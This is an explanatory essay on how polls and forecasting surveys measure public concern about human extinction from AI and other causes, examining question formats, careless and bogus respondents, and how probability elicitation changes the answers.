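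Polls that limit respondents' choices can also overstate concern about AI. Someone who gives AI one chance in 100,000 of causing extinction, and every other cause less than that, will name AI when forced to choose, even though it hardly worries them. Such polls show how people rank the dangers but not how likely they think each one is, so the 4% in the single-choice poll doesn't estimate how many Americans took the danger from AI seriously.

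Elsey and Moss also asked respondents in the single-choice poll how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 50 years. They estimate that 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely. If only 4% named AI as the most likely cause, then at least four-fifths of those adults named something else.

AI's share falls partly because respondents made fewer choices in each successive poll in this sequence. The nine concern figures in YouGov's 2023 poll add up to 418%, so the average respondent was at least somewhat concerned about four causes. The shares in the August 2025 list add up to 208%, or about two choices each, although people could make three. In the single-choice poll, everybody had one. AI's share would therefore have fallen even if AI had received the same portion of all choices in each poll.

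AI received 11% of the expressions of concern in 2023, 8% of the choices in the August 2025 list and 4% of the single choices, while nuclear weapons received 16%, 26% and 42%. The lists differed, so these shares are rough, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI is the fourth or fifth worry for many people and the first for few. Pandemics show a milder version of AI's pattern, with 13% in each of the first two formats and 8% in the last.

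The open-ended result needs a further explanation, because Britons could give three answers and nearly all of them did. Elsey and Moss compare their figures with a 2023 YouGov poll, in which Britons could choose up to three causes from a list and mostly picked about two. Climate change rose from 38% on the list to 58% in people's own words, pandemics from 29% to 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events from 20% to 25%. Nuclear war fell from 55% to 42%, but many people who would have ticked it on a list presumably just wrote "war". AI fell by about half, from 17% to 9%, when people gave more answers but had no list to remind them of it.

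Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of the idea unprompted but find it plausible once somebody mentions it, which fits Yudkowsky's account of availability. Or they may think of it but keep it to themselves because it might look silly, whereas seeing it listed as an option suggests that the answer is acceptable. The Practical Ethics blog called this social silliness.

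The evidence on whether people hide this belief is thin. In the American poll, Elsey and Moss asked respondents what share of the population thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years. People who won't admit to an embarrassing opinion may still report honestly how common they think it is. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% of people expressed the belief themselves. The gap could mean that some were hiding the belief, but it could equally mean that people are bad at guessing what others think. Elsey and Moss say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

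### Who ranks AI higher

The ranking varies between groups, and some of the variation comes from the format. In the August 2025 list, 18% of the 286 Republicans and 12% of the 406 Democrats chose AI, a difference that could well be chance. But Elsey and Moss had also found Republicans more likely than Democrats to choose AI in their single-choice poll (6% against 3%), and in Britain, voters for Reform, the furthest right of the parties compared, tended to be the most likely to bring up AI.

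Climate change probably accounts for much of this. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats chose it, compared with only 12% of Republicans. A Democrat who picks nuclear war and climate change has one choice left, and often uses it on a pandemic (35% of Democrats chose one). A Republican who leaves out climate change has an extra choice available. Elsey and Moss suggest that something similar happened among Reform voters, and they point out that separate ratings would settle the question, since rating one danger highly doesn't prevent a person from rating another just as highly. YouGov's ratings from September 2026 go the other way, with more liberals than conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity. The comparison is loose, because there was a year of news between the two polls and ideology isn't the same as party, but it is still a reason not to read the list as evidence that Republicans fear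 AI more.

Among Republicans, AI also outpolled climate change, 18% to 12%, and came within a point of a pandemic. The lead over climate change is again small enough to be chance. But even a tie is hard to explain if people rank dangers by precedent alone, since Republicans have lived through the same weather as Democrats. For Republicans, political allegiance seems to matter more than which danger has better-known examples.

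Age makes a larger difference. In the April 2023 ratings, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found no such age difference for nuclear weapons. Concern about AI was therefore almost as common as concern about nuclear weapons among adults under 30, but less than half as common among those aged 65 and over. When YouGov used the list in 2025, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI, 20% chose a pandemic and 61% chose nuclear war. Young adults may worry about AI nearly as much as about nuclear weapons but still choose nuclear war far more often when they have to pick.

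The gap between concern about nuclear weapons and concern about AI was also smaller among frequent users of AI tools. The share concerned about nuclear weapons was 7 points higher than the share concerned about AI in that group, and 32 points higher among people who never used the tools. We would expect this pattern if AI ranks lower because it is unfamiliar. But age could also explain it, since frequent users are probably younger than people who never use the tools.

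### Precedent, strangeness and judgement

None of these threats has ever wiped out humanity, but nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and pandemics have killed tens of millions of people. AI had caused no comparable smaller disaster when these respondents gave their answers. They may have ranked it low because the idea seemed strange, because they lacked examples, or because they had weighed the dangers and judged the others more likely. The ranking alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but how people ranked the other causes gives some hints.

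Asteroids fit the ranking prediction worst. If people ranked dangers by what has happened to human beings, asteroids would be near the bottom, because none has killed a large number of people in recorded history. Yet asteroids ranked above AI in five of the six rows of the table. In the single-choice poll, they also ranked above pandemics, in April 2023, when covid was barely past. Asteroids are famous for the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and they have been the subject of several films. To explain these results, the theory would have to count any vivid example as a precedent, however old.

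The asteroid result also doesn't look like careful estimation. Elsey and Moss gave Britons a limit of 100 years, and cosmic events still got 25% against AI's 9%. One could defend that result if there were no time limit, because the chance of a large impact adds up over a million years or more. 80,000 Hours considers extinction by climate change unlikely and extinction by asteroid even less likely, because collisions with anything big enough to cause a mass extinction are extremely rare.

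The war in Ukraine shows more clearly how an example can affect people's answers. In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war from the list of likely causes of extinction. After Russia invaded, YouGov found that the figure had jumped to 61%, while the other causes stayed about the same. The rise fits availability, because the news gave people a reason to think about nuclear weapons. It was also a sensible response, because the invasion and the threats that came with it made nuclear war more likely. Answers to this question respond to events, and AI's own share rose by ten points in Britain during the AI boom of 2023, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). If people had dismissed the risk from AI as absurd, their answers ought to have been harder to shift.

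Pandemics did not rank first, even though covid was a far larger and more recent example than any nuclear event since 1945. According to Yudkowsky, people on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and people may think about pandemics the same way. Nearly everyone survived covid, so living through it makes another pandemic easy to imagine but perhaps makes extinction by pandemic harder to believe in. This is conjecture, as none of the polls asked people for their reasons.

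### How forecasters order the same dangers

If the public's ranking is a considered estimate, people who are paid to think about these risks should rank them similarly. The best-known attempt to collect estimates from such people is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Answers to the long-range questions could not be checked until 2100, so for those the institute paid participants partly for predicting what the other participants would answer.

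The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median probabilities.

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
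| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction by AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100. They put the chance of extinction from engineered and natural diseases combined at only 0.012%, and from all causes that do not originate with humans at 0.0043%. They ranked nuclear war above disease, and disease above natural causes such as asteroids, as most of the polls did. Their main difference from the public was that they ranked AI first.

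For catastrophe, though, the superforecasters agreed with the public and put nuclear war first at every date. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure helps explain why their two rankings differ. By 2100, about 18% of AI catastrophes would end humanity (0.38/2.13), but only about 2% of nuclear ones would (0.074/4). These ratios are rough because they compare medians, not one person's beliefs, but they fit a common view among people who study the subject that a nuclear war could be horrifying without coming close to killing everyone. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 2025 that even if AI somehow set off all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, people are too widely scattered for the weapons to reach them all, and some would survive and rebuild.

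This suggests an explanation for AI's low rank that has little to do with absurdity. Respondents who take "human extinction" to mean a disaster that kills a great many people will rank nuclear war above AI, and the superforecasters would agree with them about that kind of disaster. The high rank of climate change fits this explanation, since few specialists expect it to kill everyone, but it is a natural answer to a question about what will harm humanity most. The time horizon also matters. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, so they would also agree with respondents who ranked nuclear war higher because they were thinking only of the next few years.

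The experts' figures were higher, but the order was the same. The AI experts gave extinction by AI a 3% chance by 2100. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear war was 0.55%. Each group of specialists may take its own subject more seriously than others do, so comparing their figures is less informative than comparing those of the superforecasters, who judged every cause. The selection of experts is also a problem. Extinction by AI is a standard concern in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

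The superforecasters' answers don't settle which order is right either. They earned their name on questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has checked their accuracy over decades. The 16 of them who were best at predicting the other participants' answers put extinction by AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Forecasters of this kind also gave lower probabilities for every other danger, so AI may well still have ranked first, but the probabilities are so small that a modest change in the estimates could reorder the list.

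All of these forecasts date from 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since. The Lancet Commission on 21st-Century Global Threats to Health has made a more recent expert assessment. *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100*, an October 2026 summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that the commission examined 17 threats and named two, malicious use of AI and nuclear conflict, as risks of human extinction over the next 75 years, though it called both unlikely. The commission placed the climate crisis and natural pandemics in a lower group of threats that could cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life. It therefore agrees with the public about nuclear war but disagrees about climate change.

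Threats can also overlap, which is a weakness in every poll that makes people choose only one. The commission's definition of the AI threat includes the use of AI to create biological weapons. Vermeer's team looked at how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pandemics or changes to the climate, and found an engineered pandemic the most plausible of the three. A respondent who most fears a pandemic designed with the help of AI may reasonably choose "a pandemic", and the pollster will then count her among the people who did not think of AI.

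## How people answer about far-fetched causes of extinction

The polls are evidence against the prediction that people would dismiss AI-caused extinction as absurd only if people who find a danger ridiculous say so when polled. YouGov's follow-up poll of April 2023 can help check this, because YouGov asked about nine causes of extinction, including some that few specialists worry about. It found that 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and 25% thought this at least somewhat likely. Thirty-one percent were concerned about extinction from a worldwide inability to have children.

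If a quarter of the public will express concern about aliens, the 46% who express concern about AI is weaker evidence that people take the risk seriously. Either many people sincerely worry about things that sound absurd, or the question counts people as worried who aren't.

### Rating aliens and choosing them

Far fewer respondents picked aliens when they were limited to a few causes. In August 2025 YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 2% chose an alien invasion and 3% a zombie apocalypse. The question recorded only people's top choices, so the other 98% don't necessarily dismiss an alien invasion. The 25% who were concerned about an invasion include people who were only "somewhat" concerned, so that figure doesn't show that a quarter of Americans worry seriously about one.

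Aliens' share on the list was about a twelfth of their share on the scale, compared with about a third for AI and five-sixths for nuclear war. If AI's share had fallen as steeply as aliens' did, it would have been about 4% on the list instead of 16%. This is only modest evidence that people take AI more seriously than aliens, because the two polls used different samples and different lists, and a limit of three choices always reduces the shares of lower-ranked causes most.

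YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults both kinds of question. They chose up to three likely causes of extinction, then said whether the government should develop "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. Only 2% chose aliens as a likely cause, but 15% wanted plans for them. The figures rose from 5% to 20% for a religious apocalypse and from 7% to 43% for AI. In its article on the results, YouGov treated support for plans as the clearer guide to what people find plausible. That seems generous, because respondents gave up nothing by supporting a plan and might want one even for a threat they consider very remote. In Australia, where YouGov also asked about plans, 23% wanted one for an alien invasion and 35% for AI.

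In January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, a British poll asked whether the government should plan for various threats and let people answer "no". 62% said no for an alien invasion and 53% for a religious apocalypse, but only 33% for AI and 8% for nuclear war. Some of them may have thought that planning would be useless. Still, most Britons were willing to reject planning for a threat that sounded silly, and about half as many rejected it for AI as for aliens.

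### Extinction in general and its causes

In the April 2023 poll, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race in general. More were concerned about AI causing it, and more were concerned about each of four other causes.

Individual respondents were much less consistent than these totals suggest. YouGov reports that 17% were not at least somewhat concerned about any of the nine causes, so 83% were concerned about at least one. Since only 43% had expressed concern about the end of the human race, at least 40% of the sample did not express that concern but, a few minutes later, expressed concern about a particular way it could happen.

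YouGov attributes the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, which would fit if naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine and so seem more probable. But the fallacy is an error in judging probability, and respondents were rating how concerned they were. The answers about likelihood don't show the fallacy either, because the questions covered different periods. 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, with no deadline given, while 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a millennium.

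People may also have answered about the cause and paid little attention to the outcome. Someone who dreads nuclear war will probably say she is concerned about nuclear war ending the human race, even if she expects survivors. Likewise, some of the 46% may have disliked or distrusted AI for other reasons. The figure would then be a poor count of people who fear extinction. But that does little to support the prediction that people would dismiss the idea as absurd, because anyone who found it laughable could easily have answered "not at all concerned".

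### Answers that people do not mean

Survey researchers also worry about answers that reflect no opinion. The best-known problem is acquiescence bias, the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question. It raises measured agreement with every item, and it matters most for claims that few people believe. According to *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, experiments by Hill and Roberts (2023) showed that it inflates estimates of belief in conspiracy theories.

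Careless answering means responding without reading properly. The answers can look random, but *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) notes that careless people also click in patterns, such as 1-2-3-4-5 down the page, and that many start a long questionnaire attentively and stop caring partway through. YouGov often asks its extinction questions in long questionnaires. The August 2025 survey had 66 questions besides those in the published results.

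Some people read a poll question and answer it as a joke. When YouGov asked Britons in 2016 how they would spend their last 24 hours on Earth, three said they would take YouGov polls. Joke answers raise the figures only for options that respondents find funny, so they could easily account for some of the answers naming zombies and aliens, and perhaps for a few naming robots.

Another problem with opt-in panels is that some people join only for the small rewards they pay. Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, calls these people bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew test on 11,114 Americans in November 2024. The questionnaire included four trap questions to which the honest answer was almost certainly no.

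- 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up.
- 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920.
- 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.
- 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built.

In all, 18% fell for at least one trap. Before Pew removed these people, 7% of the sample had answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions, and afterwards only 1% had. On average, an answer gained 7 percentage points from appearing first in a list instead of last, and removing these people cut the gain to 3 points. Bogus respondents will therefore tend to inflate concern if "very concerned" comes first on the screen.

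Pew drew this sample from Lucid Marketplace, a commercial exchange for survey respondents, so we can't assume the 18% holds for YouGov's panel. But YouGov's panel produced a notorious result in December 2023, when 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in an Economist/YouGov poll that "the Holocaust is a myth". Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the poll "almost certainly wrong". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed when Pew put the same question to a panel it recruits by randomly sampling addresses.

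### A worst case

To illustrate how far such people could have distorted the AI figure, suppose that half of YouGov's April 2023 sample answered at random on a four-point scale. Two of the four answers count as concerned, so half of the random group, or 25% of the whole sample, would appear concerned about any cause, including AI. The figure for aliens is also 25%, so in this scenario no attentive respondent would have been worried about aliens.

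More generally, if a share *r* of the sample is careless and a share *c* of the careless answers count as concerned, the true figure among attentive people is (observed − *r* × *c*) / (1 − *r*). For AI this gives (46 − 25) / 50, or 42%. The same correction reduces the figure for aliens to zero but lowers the figure for AI by only four points, because random answers pull every result towards 50%, and AI was already close to 50%.

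Automatic agreement would distort the AI figure more. If 25% of the sample had ticked "concerned" for everything, then among everyone else, concern about aliens would again fall to zero, but concern about AI would fall to (46 − 25) / 75, or 28%. YouGov's results rule out a share that large, because only one respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. If all of those people were agreeing automatically, the figure for AI among the rest would be 40%.

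The table applies the three corrections to other causes. All the corrected figures are illustrative.

| Cause | Reported concern | If half the sample answered at random | If 25% agreed with everything | If 10% agreed with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 82% | 55% | 62% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% | 37% | 48% |
| AI | 46% | 42% | 28% | 40% |
| Act of God | 42% | 34% | 23% | 36% |
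| Asteroid | 37% | 24% | 16% | 30% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The 42% depends on the assumptions that careless people spread their answers evenly over exactly four options and are equally common on every item. It also depends on all of them reaching the question about concern, although YouGov did not ask that question of anyone who had answered "impossible" on likelihood. The last assumption is that nobody was sincerely concerned about aliens.

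How much of the result random clicking could explain depends on the number of answers offered. YouGov's first poll that April had five, the last of them presumably "not sure". With five answers, people clicking at random would be counted as concerned 40% of the time, so 62.5% of the sample would have to be clicking at random to produce the 25% for aliens. Concern about nuclear weapons among the attentive respondents would then be (66 − 25) / 37.5, or 109%, which is impossible. So if the follow-up used the same five answers, random clicking can't explain the whole result for aliens.

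Mercer gives a reason to doubt that careless respondents answer at random. In Pew's 2024 survey, the people who gave the lowest-quality answers claimed to have voted for Donald Trump by a margin of about 30 points, whichever candidate's name came first. In an earlier Pew study, people who said yes to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020. Mercer suggests that many of these respondents pick the winner. According to *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026), researchers typically don't know which form of carelessness dominates a survey, and assuming the wrong one can bias their estimate of how common carelessness is.

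### How careless were YouGov's respondents?

YouGov's later polls suggest that far fewer than half of respondents answer at random. In September 2025, after a date that some preachers had set for the Rapture, YouGov asked 1,101 Americans whether any person living today knows when the world will end. They could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and 1% said yes. If half had answered at random, about 17% would have said yes. Allowing for rounding, the result is consistent with at most about 5% answering at random and hardly anyone saying yes to everything. Two questions later, the same people were asked to choose likely causes of extinction, and 2% chose aliens, as usual.

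That sample is two and a half years more recent than the one that rated the aliens, and YouGov may have removed careless respondents from its panel in between. People may also pay more attention to a question about the end of the world than to the eighth item in a grid. But the result is hard to reconcile with a panel where many people don't read the questions, and 40% or a little more seems a better estimate for AI than 28%.

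Monmouth University (2023) polled a random sample of Americans early that year, rather than an opt-in panel, and found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015. "Could pose a risk" is milder than "will cause the end", so the two polls should differ somewhat. Still, if bogus respondents had created most of the concern about AI, a poll largely free of them should have found much less of it.

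### The age gap

In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. This gap is more suspect than the overall figure, because Pew has repeatedly found bogus answers concentrated among people who claim to be under 30. In one of its opt-in surveys, 12% of that group said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. These respondents may not be young. Pew's researchers think some people lie about their age because pollsters are short of young respondents and so are less likely to screen them out.

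Random clicking and automatic agreement probably don't explain the whole age gap. If people under 30 were really no more concerned than people over 65, at 30%, random clicking on the four options could not lift their figure to 60%, because even if all of them clicked at random, only about 50% would appear concerned. Automatic agreement could, but 43% of the group would have to be doing it (0.57 × 30 + 43 ≈ 60). That would also have raised their figures for nuclear weapons and world war, but YouGov found no age difference on either.

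Automatic agreement quite possibly explains part of the gap. If it caused the whole difference between 3% and 20% on the Holocaust question, it affected about 18% of YouGov's respondents under 30. Without them, 52% of the remaining young adults were concerned about AI. Pew also repeated a question on abortion from the same poll, and the share of young adults opposed fell from 48% to 23%. If automatic agreement caused that difference too, it affected about 32% of the group, and only 41% of the rest were concerned about AI. These are rough upper estimates, since Pew mentions other faults in the Holocaust question, such as the ambiguity of "myth". Even so, they leave a gap of 11 to 22 points.

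Little of the age gap in answers about AI is specific to AI. YouGov found gaps about as large for climate change, asteroids, alien invasion, acts of God and infertility, and 62% of young adults were concerned about extinction in general, compared with 29% of the oldest. Young respondents gave higher ratings to most causes other than war. When people had to choose causes from a list in August 2025, 21% of those under 30 and 11% of the oldest group chose AI, but 6% of the young and none of the oldest also chose zombies. Six weeks later the gap for AI had shrunk, with 11% of the young and 9% of the oldest choosing it.

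Monmouth's release, as NJB Magazine reprinted it, describes concern as decreasing with age but gives 61% for people aged 55 and over. The figure for all adults was 55%, which means people under 55 were less concerned, so either the description or the 61% is wrong. If the 61% is right, older people were more concerned in this poll, which used a random sample. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the claim that young Americans fear AI more.

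### Sincere belief

Some people who express concern about aliens or an act of God may mean it. In YouGov's September 2025 poll, 61% said that God definitely exists, and 46% said that the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation will happen, including 14% who expected it in their lifetime. These beliefs may help explain why 62% had called an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Other respondents may have taken "act of God" to mean events such as earthquakes. 80,000 Hours said it was hard to know whether people took the phrase figuratively or literally.

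People can also leave out a sincere belief when they choose from a list. Only 14% of the September sample chose a religious apocalypse among their three likely causes of extinction, so at least 32% of the sample expected Revelation's end of the world and did not choose it. Perhaps they thought nuclear war would come first, or they don't count Revelation as extinction, since 42% believed that some people would definitely or probably be taken to heaven. The social psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia.

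There is less evidence that people answer sincerely about aliens, but someone who believes aliens exist could honestly call an invasion somewhat likely if the question sets no time limit.

If most of these answers are sincere, they give no reason to lower the figure for AI, and they are further evidence against the absurdity heuristic, because a substantial minority won't dismiss even an alien invasion. They do show that the threshold for "somewhat concerned" is low. If the answers are mostly noise, the corrections above apply, but about 40% of attentive respondents were still concerned about AI.

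The same September poll shows that Americans will dismiss an apocalypse when the claim is definite enough. Among those who had heard that the Rapture would happen on 23 September, 70% said they had thought it definitely would not happen, and 13% said it probably would not. YouGov asked them two days after the date had passed, so hindsight must have raised these figures. Even among Trump voters, two-thirds of whom expected the world to end as Revelation describes, 52% chose "definitely would not happen". When asked about AI in April 2023, one person in ten chose "impossible", the nearest equivalent answer. YouGov's article does not give the share who called an alien invasion impossible, which would have been the most direct comparison.

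## What happens when people must give a probability

Someone who calls extinction "somewhat likely" could have almost any probability in mind, so some researchers have asked for a number instead. The numbers depend heavily on how the researchers ask for them.

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked US adults how likely it was, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It sampled 2,503 people through Prolific and kept the 2,407 who answered the questions and passed two attention checks. After adjusting the results to match the adult population, it estimated that the median answer would be 15% and the mean 26%. The most common answer would be about 1%, and 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

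The three averages differ because the answers are lopsided. Many of the low answers are 0% or 1%, while the high answers can fall anywhere from 15% to 100%, so no single high number needs to be common even though half the population answered in that range. The median depends only on the middle answer, so it would be 15% whether everyone in the lower half said 14% or zero. The median alone therefore doesn't show the large group near zero.

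The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, so the lower half of respondents must average between 0% and 15%, and the upper half between 37% and 52%. The median isn't a typical opinion in any useful sense. Rethink Priorities itself warns against summarising such answers with one number and recommends showing the whole distribution.

Some of the high answers may not be estimates. People say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and they have few other ways to express that in a box that only accepts a percentage. If a fifth of the respondents had typed 50 for that reason, the mean among everyone else would be (26 − 0.2 × 50) / 0.8, or 20%. Researchers can try to prevent this by explaining the scale first. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not and 0% means it is certain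 never to happen. That may discourage people from using 50% to mean "I don't know", but those with no idea still have to enter a number.

The June questionnaire also contained a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Prominent AI researchers had signed the statement. If respondents read it before giving their percentages, they may have given higher ones.

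Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023 offered answers in words instead of percentages and asked about shorter periods of 10 and 50 years. Elsey and Moss reported that the most common answer was "not at all likely". According to the June report, 66% gave this answer, presumably to the 10-year question. The shorter periods account for much of the difference between this result and the median of 15% two months later. If the risk is the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 is about a 10% chance over 50 years and a 2% chance over 10, which many people would call "not at all likely".

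### What people mean by 1%

*Public opinion about existential risk* describes a July 2018 survey in which 395 Americans typed in the percentage chance of human extinction, from any cause, over three periods. The write-up gives enough detail to reconstruct roughly how the answers were spread.

| Answer | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
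| Above 0% but below 1% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 1% | 19% | 12% | 9% |
| Above 1% but below 50% | 36% | 51% | 51% |
| 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| *Median answer* | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| *Mean answer* | 8% | 16% | 29% |

Hardly anyone answered between 0% and 1%, although that range includes one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to type 0.0001, round to 0, or put 1 to show that it isn't impossible. The survey's author suspected that many of the zeros came from rounding. So a zero doesn't always mean "impossible", and 1% may often mean "hardly any chance" rather than one in a hundred.

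An earlier survey by Randle and Eckersley made that confusion likely. They asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries about the chance of extinction within 100 years. The lowest answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". Of those surveyed, 24% put the chance at 50% or more, compared with 13% of the Americans who typed their own numbers in 2018. The labels may explain part of that gap, though the countries and years differed too.

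Even people used to weighing evidence may treat a fairly large percentage as a small one. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In his retelling, she said she had to be an optimist and that the chance wasn't zero, but maybe 15%. The median answer in Rethink Priorities' poll was also 15%, so some respondents near the middle may have thought they were giving a reassuring answer.

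When so few people answer between "almost nothing" and 1%, the median can jump without much change in opinion. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys that offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of over 200 people read the same wording, yet the median chance of extinction within 50 years was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, a factor of 100,000. If 51% of one sample choose 1% or more and 49% choose a minuscule number, the median will be at least 1%. If those shares are reversed in the next sample, the median will be minuscule, although each share has changed by only two percentage points. Something like this probably happened in Greenberg's surveys, because their means ranged only from 11% to 18%.

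### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

A survey attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament showed an even larger jump after the institute deliberately changed the question. The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific to compare ordinary people with its superforecasters and experts. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 5% lies between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

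The institute then gave the same group a second questionnaire, which began with ten examples of known probabilities. They included the chance that a tossed coin lands tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now had to fill in X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

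The all-cause figure fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the AI figure fell by a factor of 600,000. Read literally, the median graduate now considered the end of humanity by 2100 fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning. With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance amounts to about 530. A government that weighed costs against expected deaths would spend enormous sums on a 5% risk but very little on a 1-in-15-million risk.

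The median can change that much without everyone's answer changing by as much. In the 2018 survey, which also had a median of 5% over 100 years, 24% of people answered below 1%. If the graduates' percentages were similarly spread, at least another 26% of them must have gone from 1% or more down to 1 in 15 million or less, because at least half the group ended up there. The others may have moved only a little, but a quarter of the group is still a lot of people to change their answers so drastically.

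The graduates also predicted the year in which humanity would go extinct, and their median was 2500. If that means an even chance of extinction by 2500, and the risk stays constant, the chance by 2100 is about 11%, fairly close to the 5% they gave when asked for a percentage. Someone who believed the chance by 2100 was 1 in 15 million, and that the risk would stay constant after that, would have had to write a date about 800 million years away. Few people would think of such a date, so the question about years may also have pulled estimates upward.

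### Two possible anchors

Either questionnaire could have caused anchoring, in which a number or range already in view pulls a person's estimate toward it. One reader, commenting on the institute's announcement of the results, argued that asking for a percentage makes people think of the range from 1 to 99. He pointed out that people usually see percentages in forecasts of events such as elections, where the chances are middling, but see odds of 1 in X in connection with lotteries. To him, a 0.1% chance sounded low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounded high, although they are the same. If he is right, the format made the 5% figure too high.

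Another reader suspected that the examples influenced the answers, since people who had just read about lightning and newborn presidents might choose a number close to one of those. Karger's later work gives this some support. When his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several people gave the lowest number that remained. Karger thought they may have had a poor grasp of small probabilities, or may have wanted to say that the risk was very low and used whichever number seemed to express that.

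The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't show which mattered more. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of format and examples. The table shows the two existing results for extinction from any cause, along with the results expected in the missing groups if only the format or only the examples mattered.

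| Format | No examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% (observed) | About 5% if only the format matters; close to zero if only the examples matter |
| 1 in X | Close to zero if only the format matters; about 5% if only the examples matter | 1 in 15 million (observed) |

Suppose the group that saw the examples and answered in percentages gave a median of 0.01%. The examples would then have lowered the percentage answer by a factor of 500, and the change of format would account for the remaining factor of 1,500. The missing group, which would have answered in odds without seeing examples such as lightning, would show whether the format has the same effect on its own.

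The reader who suspected the examples proposed a similar test, but added a group that would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If this group gave much higher answers than people who saw the rare examples, the format alone could not explain the fall.

The graduates gave their percentages before they saw the list of rare events. When researchers repeat a question and add such a list, some people may conclude that their first answer was too high and lower it to please the researchers. Random assignment would deal with this problem too.

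A few respondents may also have misunderstood the odds. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people who compare "1 in X" chances sometimes take the larger X for the larger risk, so that 1 in 700 looks more likely than 1 in 500. A graduate who made this mistake and was very afraid of extinction would have typed a very large number, which the institute would have recorded as a tiny probability.

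### Looking for a better question

Neither format is clearly the right one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* notes that percentages become awkward below 1%, where they need decimals, and suggests giving the same chance in more than one form. A survey could do this by showing respondents each answer in the other format and letting them change it before going on. An answer of 5% would appear as 1 in 20, and an answer of 1 in 15 million as 0.0000067%.

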